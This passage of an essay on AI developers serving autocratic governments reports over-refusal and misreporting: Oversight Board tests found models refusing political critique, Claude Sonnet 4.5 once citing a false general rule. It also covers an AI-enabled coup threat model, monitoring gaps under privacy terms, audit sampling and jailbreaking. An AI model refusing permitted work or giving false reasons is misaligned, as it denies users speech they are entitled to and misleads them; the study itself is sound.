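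The economists tested whether the technology worked by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are regardless of what the police have bought. In places that had bought more of the technology, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The suppliers also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before. Such a sale can therefore help the police limit unrest and also fund better products.

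The study is persuasive about Chinese policing but harder to generalize from. Chinese police already had a large network of cameras, and officers to act on a match. Places that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, though the timing alone can't show that the technology caused the decline.

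There is better evidence of what security services want from language models than of what they achieve with them. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk, using travel bookings and police records. In February 2026 the company described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

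These cases show that repression involves a lot of office work, which a general-purpose model can do without surveillance features. We can't tell from them how many more people the authorities silenced by using the model. OpenAI found both cases because it could examine what the users had typed, which it may not be able to do for a government customer.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises a longer-term worry. They argue that anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced those people would remove this check. The argument is theoretical and concerns much more capable systems than today's, but it gives a developer a reason to look at which officials its product replaces. Replacing a clerk who processes detention orders would remove someone who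 might refuse or tell a journalist, while replacing a food inspector would remove little restraint on a ruler.

The evidence strongly supports refusing to supply tools for tracking critics. The evidence that every efficient public office entrenches a dictatorship is much weaker. Shorter queues may well make a ruler more popular, but they also benefit residents. A developer would need better evidence of political harm before withholding ordinary services for that reason.

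### Health and education in Rwanda

Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda tests the idea that health and education are safe uses. Rwanda would count as an outlaw state if the UN findings about its troops in Congo are right. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum with Rwanda's government. Anthropic would support the health ministry's work against cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The education part built on an earlier arrangement and included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers.

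The health work is easy to defend. A better malaria campaign helps people who had no part in sending troops to Congo, and it contributes almost nothing to the war, so Anthropic's complicity would be very small. Health records can reveal where a person lives and who their relatives are, so the main precaution is that Anthropic should ask the ministry to keep them away from the police. Education raises fewer worries about the use of force, although a classroom model's answers about politics need separate attention.

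A third part of the agreement is harder to judge. It offers Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to software developers across the public sector. The same programmer could use Claude Code to build both a booking system for clinics and a database of opposition supporters. "Public sector" is also broad enough to include the intelligence service. Anthropic could reduce this risk by naming the eligible ministries, giving each its own account and excluding the security services. Without such limits, an agreement that is mostly about health and education could end up supplying the security services, the part of the state that worries critics most.

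### Limits on a democratic customer

Developers also set limits on how democracies use their AI, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The dispute also shows that a customer can fight back. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. The results conflict:

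- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and called the designation unconstitutional retaliation. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties" based mainly on the company's criticism, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought national security called for more deference, and decided that a company could be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives.

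The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that Congress had written the second law to stop hostile sabotage. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply because it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) supports her view. CCIA is a technology trade association, so it has an interest in suppliers' freedom to set terms, but Henderson's description of the consequence seems accurate.

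The case isn't over, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

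The Pentagon's underlying concern in the dispute was reasonable. An army that relies on a model doesn't want a private company to be able to disable it during an operation. An Emirati ministry could have the same concern, with the added worry that the company is foreign. These concerns are a reason to agree on the limits before work starts and to give notice before ending harmless services, but not to drop the limits.

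"All lawful purposes" would also be a much worse standard in Abu Dhabi than in Washington. American law restricts what the government may do to its critics, and Anthropic could ask independent judges to enforce it. Emirati law makes some criticism of the government a crime. A contract there should specify the forbidden uses instead of relying on local law to define them, and let arbitrators outside the country settle disputes.

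### Conditions and their weaknesses

A contract for the Abu Dhabi permit system could include these conditions:

| Condition | What it might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No profiling by opinion or religion, and no tracking of critics at home or abroad, whatever local law allows | Useless if nobody can detect a breach |
| Logs | A record of each request, the rule applied and the official's decision | Officials can do sensitive work on another system |
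| Outside audit | Random access to cases for an auditor independent of both parties | The state can refuse entry, and staff may be afraid to talk |
| Staged access | Food permits first, and residence permits only after a public review | Each success makes the next stage harder to refuse |
| Expiry | One-year terms that lapse unless both sides renew | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Exit | Immediate suspension for grave abuse, with notice for harmless services | The developer loses money by using it |

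OpenAI told Amnesty that, in addition to its contract terms with the Pentagon, it would use technical guardrails that refuse or redirect forbidden requests, and embedded staff to provide oversight. A food authority hardly needs embedded staff, but an Emirati police force would need them far more than the Pentagon does, because fewer other people there could notice or report an abuse.

#### What local inference hides

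Local inference can make logs much less useful to the developer. By default, when a customer connects its own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include the customer's requests and the model's answers. But a customer that wants its data kept in a region outside the United States must first get approval for special controls. The two standard ones, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, keep nearly all of the customer's content out of the logs. The customer then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies, so when the customer is a ministry, the government supervises itself.

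The loss of visibility comes from the privacy terms that go with regional service, not from the location of the chips alone. OpenAI applies similar terms in Japan and Britain, so it didn't design them for autocrats, and it requires an extra approval for the UAE. These are general terms, and the Abu Dhabi contract may have different ones. Under ChatGPT Business, a plan for ordinary companies, OpenAI temporarily keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for abuse monitoring, even if the customer stores its data elsewhere. OpenAI might therefore see more of what a small business does with its models than of what a ministry does.

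OpenAI can recover some visibility by withdrawing these privacy controls from a particular customer for particular models. It can do this after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and its staff may then review content that automated filters flag. It also offers automated safety monitoring that is compatible with Zero Data Retention. A contract with a sensitive agency could require one of these arrangements from the start, because OpenAI would otherwise have few ways to find grounds for suspicion.

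Even full monitoring would miss some abuse. A request to summarise 200 messages can look much the same whether residents sent them to complain about potholes or the police intercepted them. Residents may also not want an American company to hold copies of their permit applications. As a fair compromise, the ministry could keep the complete logs in a form it cannot alter, and an outside auditor could inspect them.

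#### How much an audit can find

Random checks are good at finding common errors but often miss rare abuses. Suppose a ministry makes 100,000 requests in a month and 50 of them concern critics. An auditor who reads 1,000 requests at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. With 5,000 requests, the chance rises to about 92%. The auditor also has to recognise the request as an abuse. An audit should therefore combine a random sample with targeted searches, such as searches for the names of people whom human rights groups report as detained.

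#### Stages, expiry and exit

OpenAI already offers fewer models in the UAE than elsewhere. Its documentation for software developers lists three that run on Emirati chips (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) and none from the newer GPT-6 family. The reason may be technical or commercial, but the gap shows that a developer can offer a country only some of its models. The older models are probably good enough for an office that checks permits.

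Expiry dates matter most where the list of customers can grow. The Inception42 agreement's five-year term is long, given how much the evidence about the UAE and Sudan changed in less than two years. OpenAI could keep the overall agreement but give each government body a one-year licence, so that someone has to review what the body is doing every year.

Leaving an AI developer is hard even for a customer with money and alternatives. After designating Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon ordered its products removed "as soon as practical" but allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A food authority that had let its experienced inspectors go might need longer, and a developer might hesitate to end its service. The contract should therefore require the authority to keep enough trained staff to check applications by hand.

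OpenAI's departure wouldn't necessarily shut the system down either. Abu Dhabi would probably keep its machine-readable regulations, and it could try to connect them to one of the open-weight models that Core42 already runs. Leaving would end OpenAI's part in an abuse, but it might only make the system work somewhat less well.

The developer also needs to be willing to use its right to leave, and deciding in advance what would trigger a suspension makes this more likely. For example, OpenAI could commit to suspending any agency's access within 48 hours of good evidence that the agency had used a model to find a peaceful critic, while continuing to serve hospitals and food inspectors for six months. The person who judges that evidence should have no responsibility for sales or fundraising in the Gulf.

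## Tuning a model to a government's laws and political line

A contract for the Abu Dhabi permit system can limit what officials do with a model's answers, but tuning gives them a say in what those answers are. A single update could teach a model both to write natural Gulf Arabic and to avoid mentioning political prisoners, and a reader might notice only the change in its Arabic.

### How developers tune a model

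Further training changes the model itself. The developer starts from a finished model and collects questions with the answers it wants, or asks people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. One common approach adjusts the weights to raise

rating − β × drift,

where the rating predicts what those judges would prefer, drift measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift. The politics enters through the rating. If the judges are Arabic teachers, the model's Arabic gets better. If they work for the interior ministry and mark down every answer that mentions political prisoners, the model learns to leave the prisoners out.

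Tuning can hide more than the other methods because it leaves no written rule to find. The user sees only a fluent answer, and an auditor who inspects the model sees only billions of numbers. A model trained to avoid criticising one ruler may also become vaguer about others, and its developer may not notice. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts its models for local markets with further training of this kind because building a new model for each country would cost too much.

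Standing instructions are text that the model receives before the user's question, such as an instruction to use formal Arabic or not to discuss the royal family. They don't change the model's weights, and the developer can revise them in minutes. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, that users typically don't see such instructions and may not know they exist. But an auditor with access can read them, which makes them much easier to check than further training.

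An output filter is a separate program that examines a question or a draft answer and blocks or replaces it. The model can still produce the forbidden answer, but the user never receives it. Users can easily notice when a filter cuts off a reply halfway, but they see no sign of a filter that sends the draft back for rewriting.

None of these methods is reliable. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can "jailbreak" them, or get around their restrictions. If people ask 100,000 questions about a ruler and the restrictions fail 1% of the time, the model will give 1,000 forbidden answers, and anyone who gets one can post a screenshot. A government that finds this intolerable will probably ask for broader restrictions, which will also block harmless questions.

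### The ChatGPT version for the Emirati government

On 6 February 2026 Albergotti reported for Semafor that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT that would accommodate the UAE's "local language, political outlook, and speech restrictions". OpenAI officials said the country's government would use it. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

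That last claim comes from a single anonymous source and describes what the customer hoped for, not what OpenAI agreed to. The parties were still working out the details. The customer's hope is easy to believe, since a government that imprisons its critics is unlikely to want a chatbot that repeats their criticisms. It is much less clear how much of this OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI planned to keep the global version of ChatGPT available in the UAE alongside the special one. Where Emirati law prohibits content, the company would restrict the global version and tell users so. In Albergotti's example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and someone who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates local law.

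Nine months later, neither OpenAI nor G42 appeared to have announced that the special version had been finished or dropped. The state news agency's account of the November agreements, which Gulf News published, doesn't mention it. A senior Abu Dhabi official said the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). Albergotti's story appeared at about that time, so the permit work and the special ChatGPT may be connected, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

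How serious a political line is depends on who reads the chatbot's answers. If only civil servants use it, to draft letters and summarise files, the line is a bit like a house style. British civil servants don't criticise ministers in official letters either. A chatbot that answers residents' questions on a government website would be more serious, and one that answers pupils' questions in school would be worse still, because pupils can't easily choose another. OpenAI's five-year agreement with Inception42 covers both government and education.

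### What OpenAI promises about local versions

OpenAI published its statement on localization on the day of the Semafor report. It argues that few countries can build frontier models, so most need to adapt the best available ones, and that governments keep asking for AI that reflects their own laws and culture. It then makes two sets of promises, one covering every use of its models and the other covering only products that it offers directly to consumers.

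| Promise | Consumer ChatGPT | A government's own version |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution or mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| No manipulation, large-scale exclusion or erosion of civic participation | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of users' privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Not promised |
| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Yes, with a possible legal exception | Not promised |
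| A notice wherever the law has led OpenAI to omit something | Yes | Not promised |

#### The exception for legal compliance

In the localization statement, OpenAI tells consumers that localization will not override the Model Spec's binding rules, and it states no exception. The October 2025 Model Spec contains nearly the same promise but adds, in brackets, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

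The two texts are compatible if complying with the law only means omitting information and disclosing the omission. But the exception would also cover a law that required chatbots to describe convicted critics as terrorists, for example. OpenAI may have foreseen something like this, because the statement also promises to identify any information OpenAI adds.

The size of the exception depends on the country. It would change little in Norway, but in the UAE, speech that damages "national unity" can carry a death sentence, and a prosecutor could probably treat most criticism of the president as such speech.

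OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, announcing the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and the minimization of harm. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. That makes a reversal on localization unlikely, but the wording of one short exception may still have changed, so anyone negotiating a contract now should check it in the new text.

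#### The promise to mark omissions

OpenAI's promise to mark omissions is strong. Each affected response should specify what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. A reader in Dubai would at least know there was something to look for elsewhere.

A notice about withheld content is much more useful when it is specific. A reader who sees "UAE law prevents ChatGPT from describing criticism of the 2024 mass trial" knows what to ask a cousin in London about, while one who sees "Some political content is unavailable" learns very little.

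The promise is also easier to keep with some methods than with others. A filter that removes a passage can insert a notice in its place, and standing instructions can tell the model to include one. But once further training has taught a model to answer without mentioning the prisoners, no program removes anything, so nothing triggers the notice. OpenAI would have to train the model to give the notice as well, or avoid using further training for legal restrictions.

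#### What the promises don't reach

OpenAI's promises about objectivity and marked omissions apply to its direct-to-consumer products. The October 2025 Model Spec only encourages companies that build on OpenAI's models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow them. OpenAI also promises never to use its own standing instructions to compromise objectivity, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) limits that promise to the same products. A ChatGPT made for the Emirati government would probably count as an organisation's version, so none of these promises would protect its users.

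OpenAI has sensible reasons for the boundary. A bank's chatbot doesn't need to give a balanced account of Emirati politics, or to explain why it won't. The Model Spec adds that companies that restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market, and that people can always turn to OpenAI's consumer products. Neither point applies well to a state like the UAE, which doesn't have to compete for its residents' business and can block those products.

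A ministry might not need OpenAI to tune a model for it. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which nobody can override, then OpenAI's system rules, then the instructions of the organisation that builds the product, then the user's. Suppose a ministry builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and tells it to leave political prisoners out of its answers. If a resident asks it to include them, the model should follow the ministry unless a root or system rule forbids this. The resident's best protection is then OpenAI's red line against manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, which covers all deployments. OpenAI doesn't specify in that passage whether a one-sided official chatbot would cross it.

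### One question and four kinds of request

A government may ask a developer to change a model's language and manners, to make omissions that the law requires and the user can see, to make omissions that the user can't see, or to make the model actively support the ruler's line. Suppose a resident of Dubai asks the chatbot, in Arabic, what people criticise about the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed.

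| What the government requests | The answer | What the resident can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Language and custom | The main criticisms, including those of the 2024 mass trial, and the government's replies, in Gulf Arabic and with the president's proper title | Who objects, and to what |
| Disclosed legal omission | A short account of the president's career, with a notice that Emirati law prevents the chatbot from describing criticism of him | That there is criticism, and that the law keeps it out |
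| Undisclosed omission | The same account without the notice | Nothing about critics, who may seem not to exist |
| Advocacy | Praise for the president's achievements, with a claim that his critics are extremists backed from abroad | That the question seems to have only one side |

Rawls's test requires that people can dissent and that officials answer them. Adapting a model to local language and customs is compatible with this, but a ministry might describe never criticising the ruler as a custom. A developer can check by translating the local answer back into English and comparing its facts with those in the global version. If the local answer leaves out a mass trial that the global version mentions, the change is an omission and not an adaptation to custom.

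Whether a disclosed omission meets Rawls's requirement depends on what the law covers. Rawls's Kazanistan might ban insulting pictures of the Prophet. A chatbot there could decline to draw one and explain why, and people who disliked the ban could still object to it in the assemblies. In the UAE, the law forbids the dissent itself, and no official has to answer it. The omission there fails Rawls's requirement, though most of the blame belongs to the law. Disclosing the omission is still worthwhile, because people can object to a restriction they can see.

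Notices also create a danger, because each one shows that somebody asked a forbidden question. If the government holds the logs, it could end up with a list of the residents who asked, and they might have been safer with no notice. OpenAI should offer notices in a government version only if officials can't connect them with particular users.

Omitting information without telling users fails Rawls's test even if the law behind the omission is reasonable. Rawls expects officials to defend the law's demands in public, and people can't ask them to defend a secret rule. Hiding the omission also isolates people. If 10,000 residents each privately object to the mass trial and the chatbot never mentions the trial, each may think hardly anyone else objects.

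Some advocacy could pass Rawls's test, because he wants officials to reply to their critics. An official chatbot could be a good place to do this. It could report what critics say about the mass trial and then give the government's reasons for the convictions, clearly labelled as the government's. That would be closer to a conscientious answer than the arrests that followed the 2011 petition for an elected council. Advocacy fails the test when it replaces the critics' objection, or when it is presented as the neutral judgement of an assistant that people also trust for medical questions. OpenAI could strengthen its red line by stating that unlabelled advocacy for a government counts as manipulation.

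### What models already refuse to write

Some models avoid criticising particular governments even though nobody has made a local version of them. The best evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The Board tested ten models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

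In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven requests. Two asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution, and two asked for material that justified or satirized violence. The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. With four targets in each place, such as the king or the government, and five repetitions, this makes

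7 requests × 10 models × 10 places × 4 targets × 5 repetitions = 14,000.

The models returned 13,524 responses, and the remaining requests failed for technical reasons. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not obviously apply to them.

The models refused to write the flyer or the limerick 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the permissive ones. They refused to give opinions 41% of the time for both groups, and nearly always refused to produce violent material for either. But when they did give an opinion, they were less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, often because of the danger to protesters.

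The averages combine very different results from different developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group. The gap is therefore not an inevitable result of how language models work.

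Some of the refusals came with false explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, at least once on the grounds that it couldn't make one about any specific political leader. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A false explanation like this is worse for a user in Riyadh or Sydney than an unexplained refusal, because it describes a general rule that doesn't exist.

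A defender of these models could argue that the refusals protect people, since a protest flyer can put someone in prison in Thailand. The models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which gives this argument some support. But the refusals also help censors suppress speech, including that of Thai exiles in Australia.

The Board could not establish why the models behave this way. Speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, one of the five permissive places, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, against an average of 7.5% for the other four. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, warns of "censorship-by-proxy" in *An Export We Don't Want* but thinks that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects.

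#### Where state influence might come from

A government's political line can plausibly reach a model through its training data. Hannah Waight and colleagues gave an open-weight model additional training on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more positive. They also found that commercial models give more favourable answers about those leaders in Chinese than in English. A government that dominates what people publish in a language can therefore influence models in that language without asking developers to do anything. This matters less for Arabic than for a language spoken in a single country, because the UAE's press is only a small part of Arabic writing.

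A model can also come to follow a government's political line through its developer's own choices. Models made in China refuse sensitive political questions much more often than models made elsewhere, and their answers are shorter and contain more errors. The difference shrinks for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it.

Censorship and ordinary caution are hard to tell apart by reading refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a test that removes the politics from a request and measures whether the model becomes more willing to answer. The researchers do this both by disguising the political intent in the wording and by erasing political concepts from the model's internal representation of the request. They take a drop in refusals as a sign of political censorship. That inference seems a little quick, since politics can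 be part of what makes a request dangerous, as with a request for the home addresses of one party's candidates. It works better for harmless requests, such as one for a limerick.

#### Checking a version made for the UAE

The Oversight Board did not test the UAE or any version made for a particular country. But its method would suit the Emirati ChatGPT well because it can detect omissions that users aren't told about. For example, it counts a flattering limerick as a refusal when the user asked for satire.

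An auditor could send the same requests to the global and the tuned versions, about the UAE's rulers and about several others, and then calculate

effect of tuning = (change in refusals about the UAE's rulers) − (change in refusals about other rulers).

Suppose, for illustration, that the refusal rate for questions about the UAE's rulers is 20% in the global version and 75% in the tuned one, while the rate for other rulers goes from 24% to 29%. The effect specific to the UAE's rulers is then 55 − 5 = 50 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes any general increase in caution, which a government might otherwise cite as an innocent explanation. OpenAI could run this test in an afternoon and publish the result for every country with its own version.

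### Whose values a local model should follow

If reasonable people disagree about morality, it is hard to see why a company in San Francisco should decide how a chatbot in Abu Dhabi talks about religion, family or government. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, took up the general problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The argument runs roughly as follows:

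1. People hold different moral beliefs, and many of these differences will last even among people who are reasonable and well informed.
2. Designing powerful AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it.
3. So the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their differences, not to find the true morality and build it in.

Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles. The first is to look for values that different traditions already share. Human rights are the leading candidate, since writers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. The second is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance and consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own position or beliefs. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation.

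The argument gives some support to adaptation, because a single global model with American assumptions would impose them on many people. But the argument also applies within countries. Emiratis disagree with one another, and foreign residents disagree with Emiratis, so a model that follows the monarchy's line imposes one doctrine on everybody else in the UAE. A government can speak for its society on this question only if it has a way to find out what people there think, which raises the problem of consultation again.

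Gabriel's three methods give fairly clear results for the four kinds of request, though he wasn't writing about government customers. Local language and manners could be acceptable under all three. Behind a veil of ignorance, someone who might turn out to be a minister, a Pakistani driver or the mother of a prisoner would have little reason to accept hidden omissions. The search for shared values also counts against hidden omissions, but less firmly, because governments that accept human rights in general disagree about how far free speech extends. Voting is the least predictable of the three. Most Emirati citizens might sincerely prefer a chatbot that doesn't criticise the president. That would be a reason to let them choose such a setting, but it wouldn't justify hiding the information from people who want it.

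### Adaptation or censorship

The first argument for adaptation is self-determination. A model that treats American customs as normal, for example when someone asks how to arrange a funeral or divide an inheritance, makes it a little harder for people to live by their own customs. Adaptation is also useful. It may, for example, let an elderly patient who speaks only Gulf Arabic use a health service she couldn't use before.

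These are good arguments for adapting language and custom, and they give some support to narrow, disclosed omissions in a country that consults its people, but they don't support the rest of the tuning. The patient gains nothing when the chatbot conceals the mass trial. OpenAI can supply the dialect without the political line, so it shouldn't treat the benefits of the dialect as a reason to supply the political line too. If the UAE insists on both or neither, we would learn a good deal about why it wants the chatbot.

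#### The state-built alternative

The third argument for adaptation is that the UAE could do all of this without OpenAI. Issandr Amrani, commenting on Albergotti's story, found it odd that the country wasn't using its own language models, even if they were less advanced. Abu Dhabi institutions have built several, including Falcon and the Arabic model Jais, and the best open-weight models from elsewhere are only months behind the closed ones. A model doesn't need frontier capability to write praise of a president. On this view, if OpenAI refused, residents would have a worse chatbot without being exposed to any less propaganda.

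This is probably right about the propaganda itself, but OpenAI would also give it a larger audience and more credibility. People consult a capable assistant every day for other reasons, so many more of them would see the official line. A resident who reads in a ministry's own chatbot that the president's critics are extremists knows this is the government's opinion, but the same sentence from ChatGPT looks like the finding of an independent source. The UAE can't build that reputation for itself, so the harm that OpenAI adds could be large even though the substitute can write the same sentence.

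Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones and dissidents can distribute their own versions. Such models may limit the damage from a censored ChatGPT among people who are already looking for other sources, but they will do less for someone who has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

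#### Whether tuning makes the developer a censor

When a ministry misuses a model it has licensed, an official commits the wrong with the developer's tool. But when the developer tunes a model to leave out information without telling users, the misleading answer is the product, and the developer's own staff have shaped it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this contribution is about as central as one can be. The developer also can't plead ignorance, since it wrote the training examples or approved the instructions. Under the UN Guiding Principles, this looks more like causing a harm than having a distant link to one.

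Newspapers under censorship have sometimes printed a blank space where the censor removed an article, which obeys the censor without deceiving readers. Filling the space with a recipe would hide the omission, and filling it with praise for the government would be propaganda. When ChatGPT tells a user that it has left something out because of a government's restrictions, it is doing the equivalent of printing the blank space. But a newspaper's readers all see the same gap and can talk about it, while a chatbot's notices reach people one at a time. OpenAI could make up for this by publishing a list, country by country, of the topics it restricts and the laws it cites.

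A defender of tuning can reply that OpenAI must either comply with the law or leave, and that if it left, residents would lose a source that is still far more open than the local press. This is a good defence of disclosed omissions in the consumer version. But under the Guiding Principles, companies should still look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them. The Oversight Board notes that some social media companies block unlawful content only inside the country concerned. OpenAI could do the same, and insist on a written legal order before it restricts a topic.

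The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when informal government pressure has influenced an answer. OpenAI's promise covers only omissions due to "legal requirements", so it would not cover those prompted by a phone call from the national security adviser's office. Such a call might have the same effect as a legal requirement on a company whose investors include a fund that the adviser chairs.

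The defence of legal necessity doesn't cover the special version for the government. A law may oblige OpenAI to restrict what it already offers in the UAE, but as far as anyone has reported, no law obliges it to build the government a chatbot with a political outlook. If OpenAI builds one, it does so by choice and for money, and it should be responsible for the content as an author would be. It could reasonably accept the work on dialect and let the government add its own labelled statements, while refusing to omit information without telling users or to include unlabelled advocacy.

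OpenAI could also make access to consumer ChatGPT a condition of the contract, and withdraw the government's version if the UAE blocks the consumer one. OpenAI justifies looser rules for organisations' versions by saying that anyone dissatisfied with one can always turn to consumer ChatGPT.
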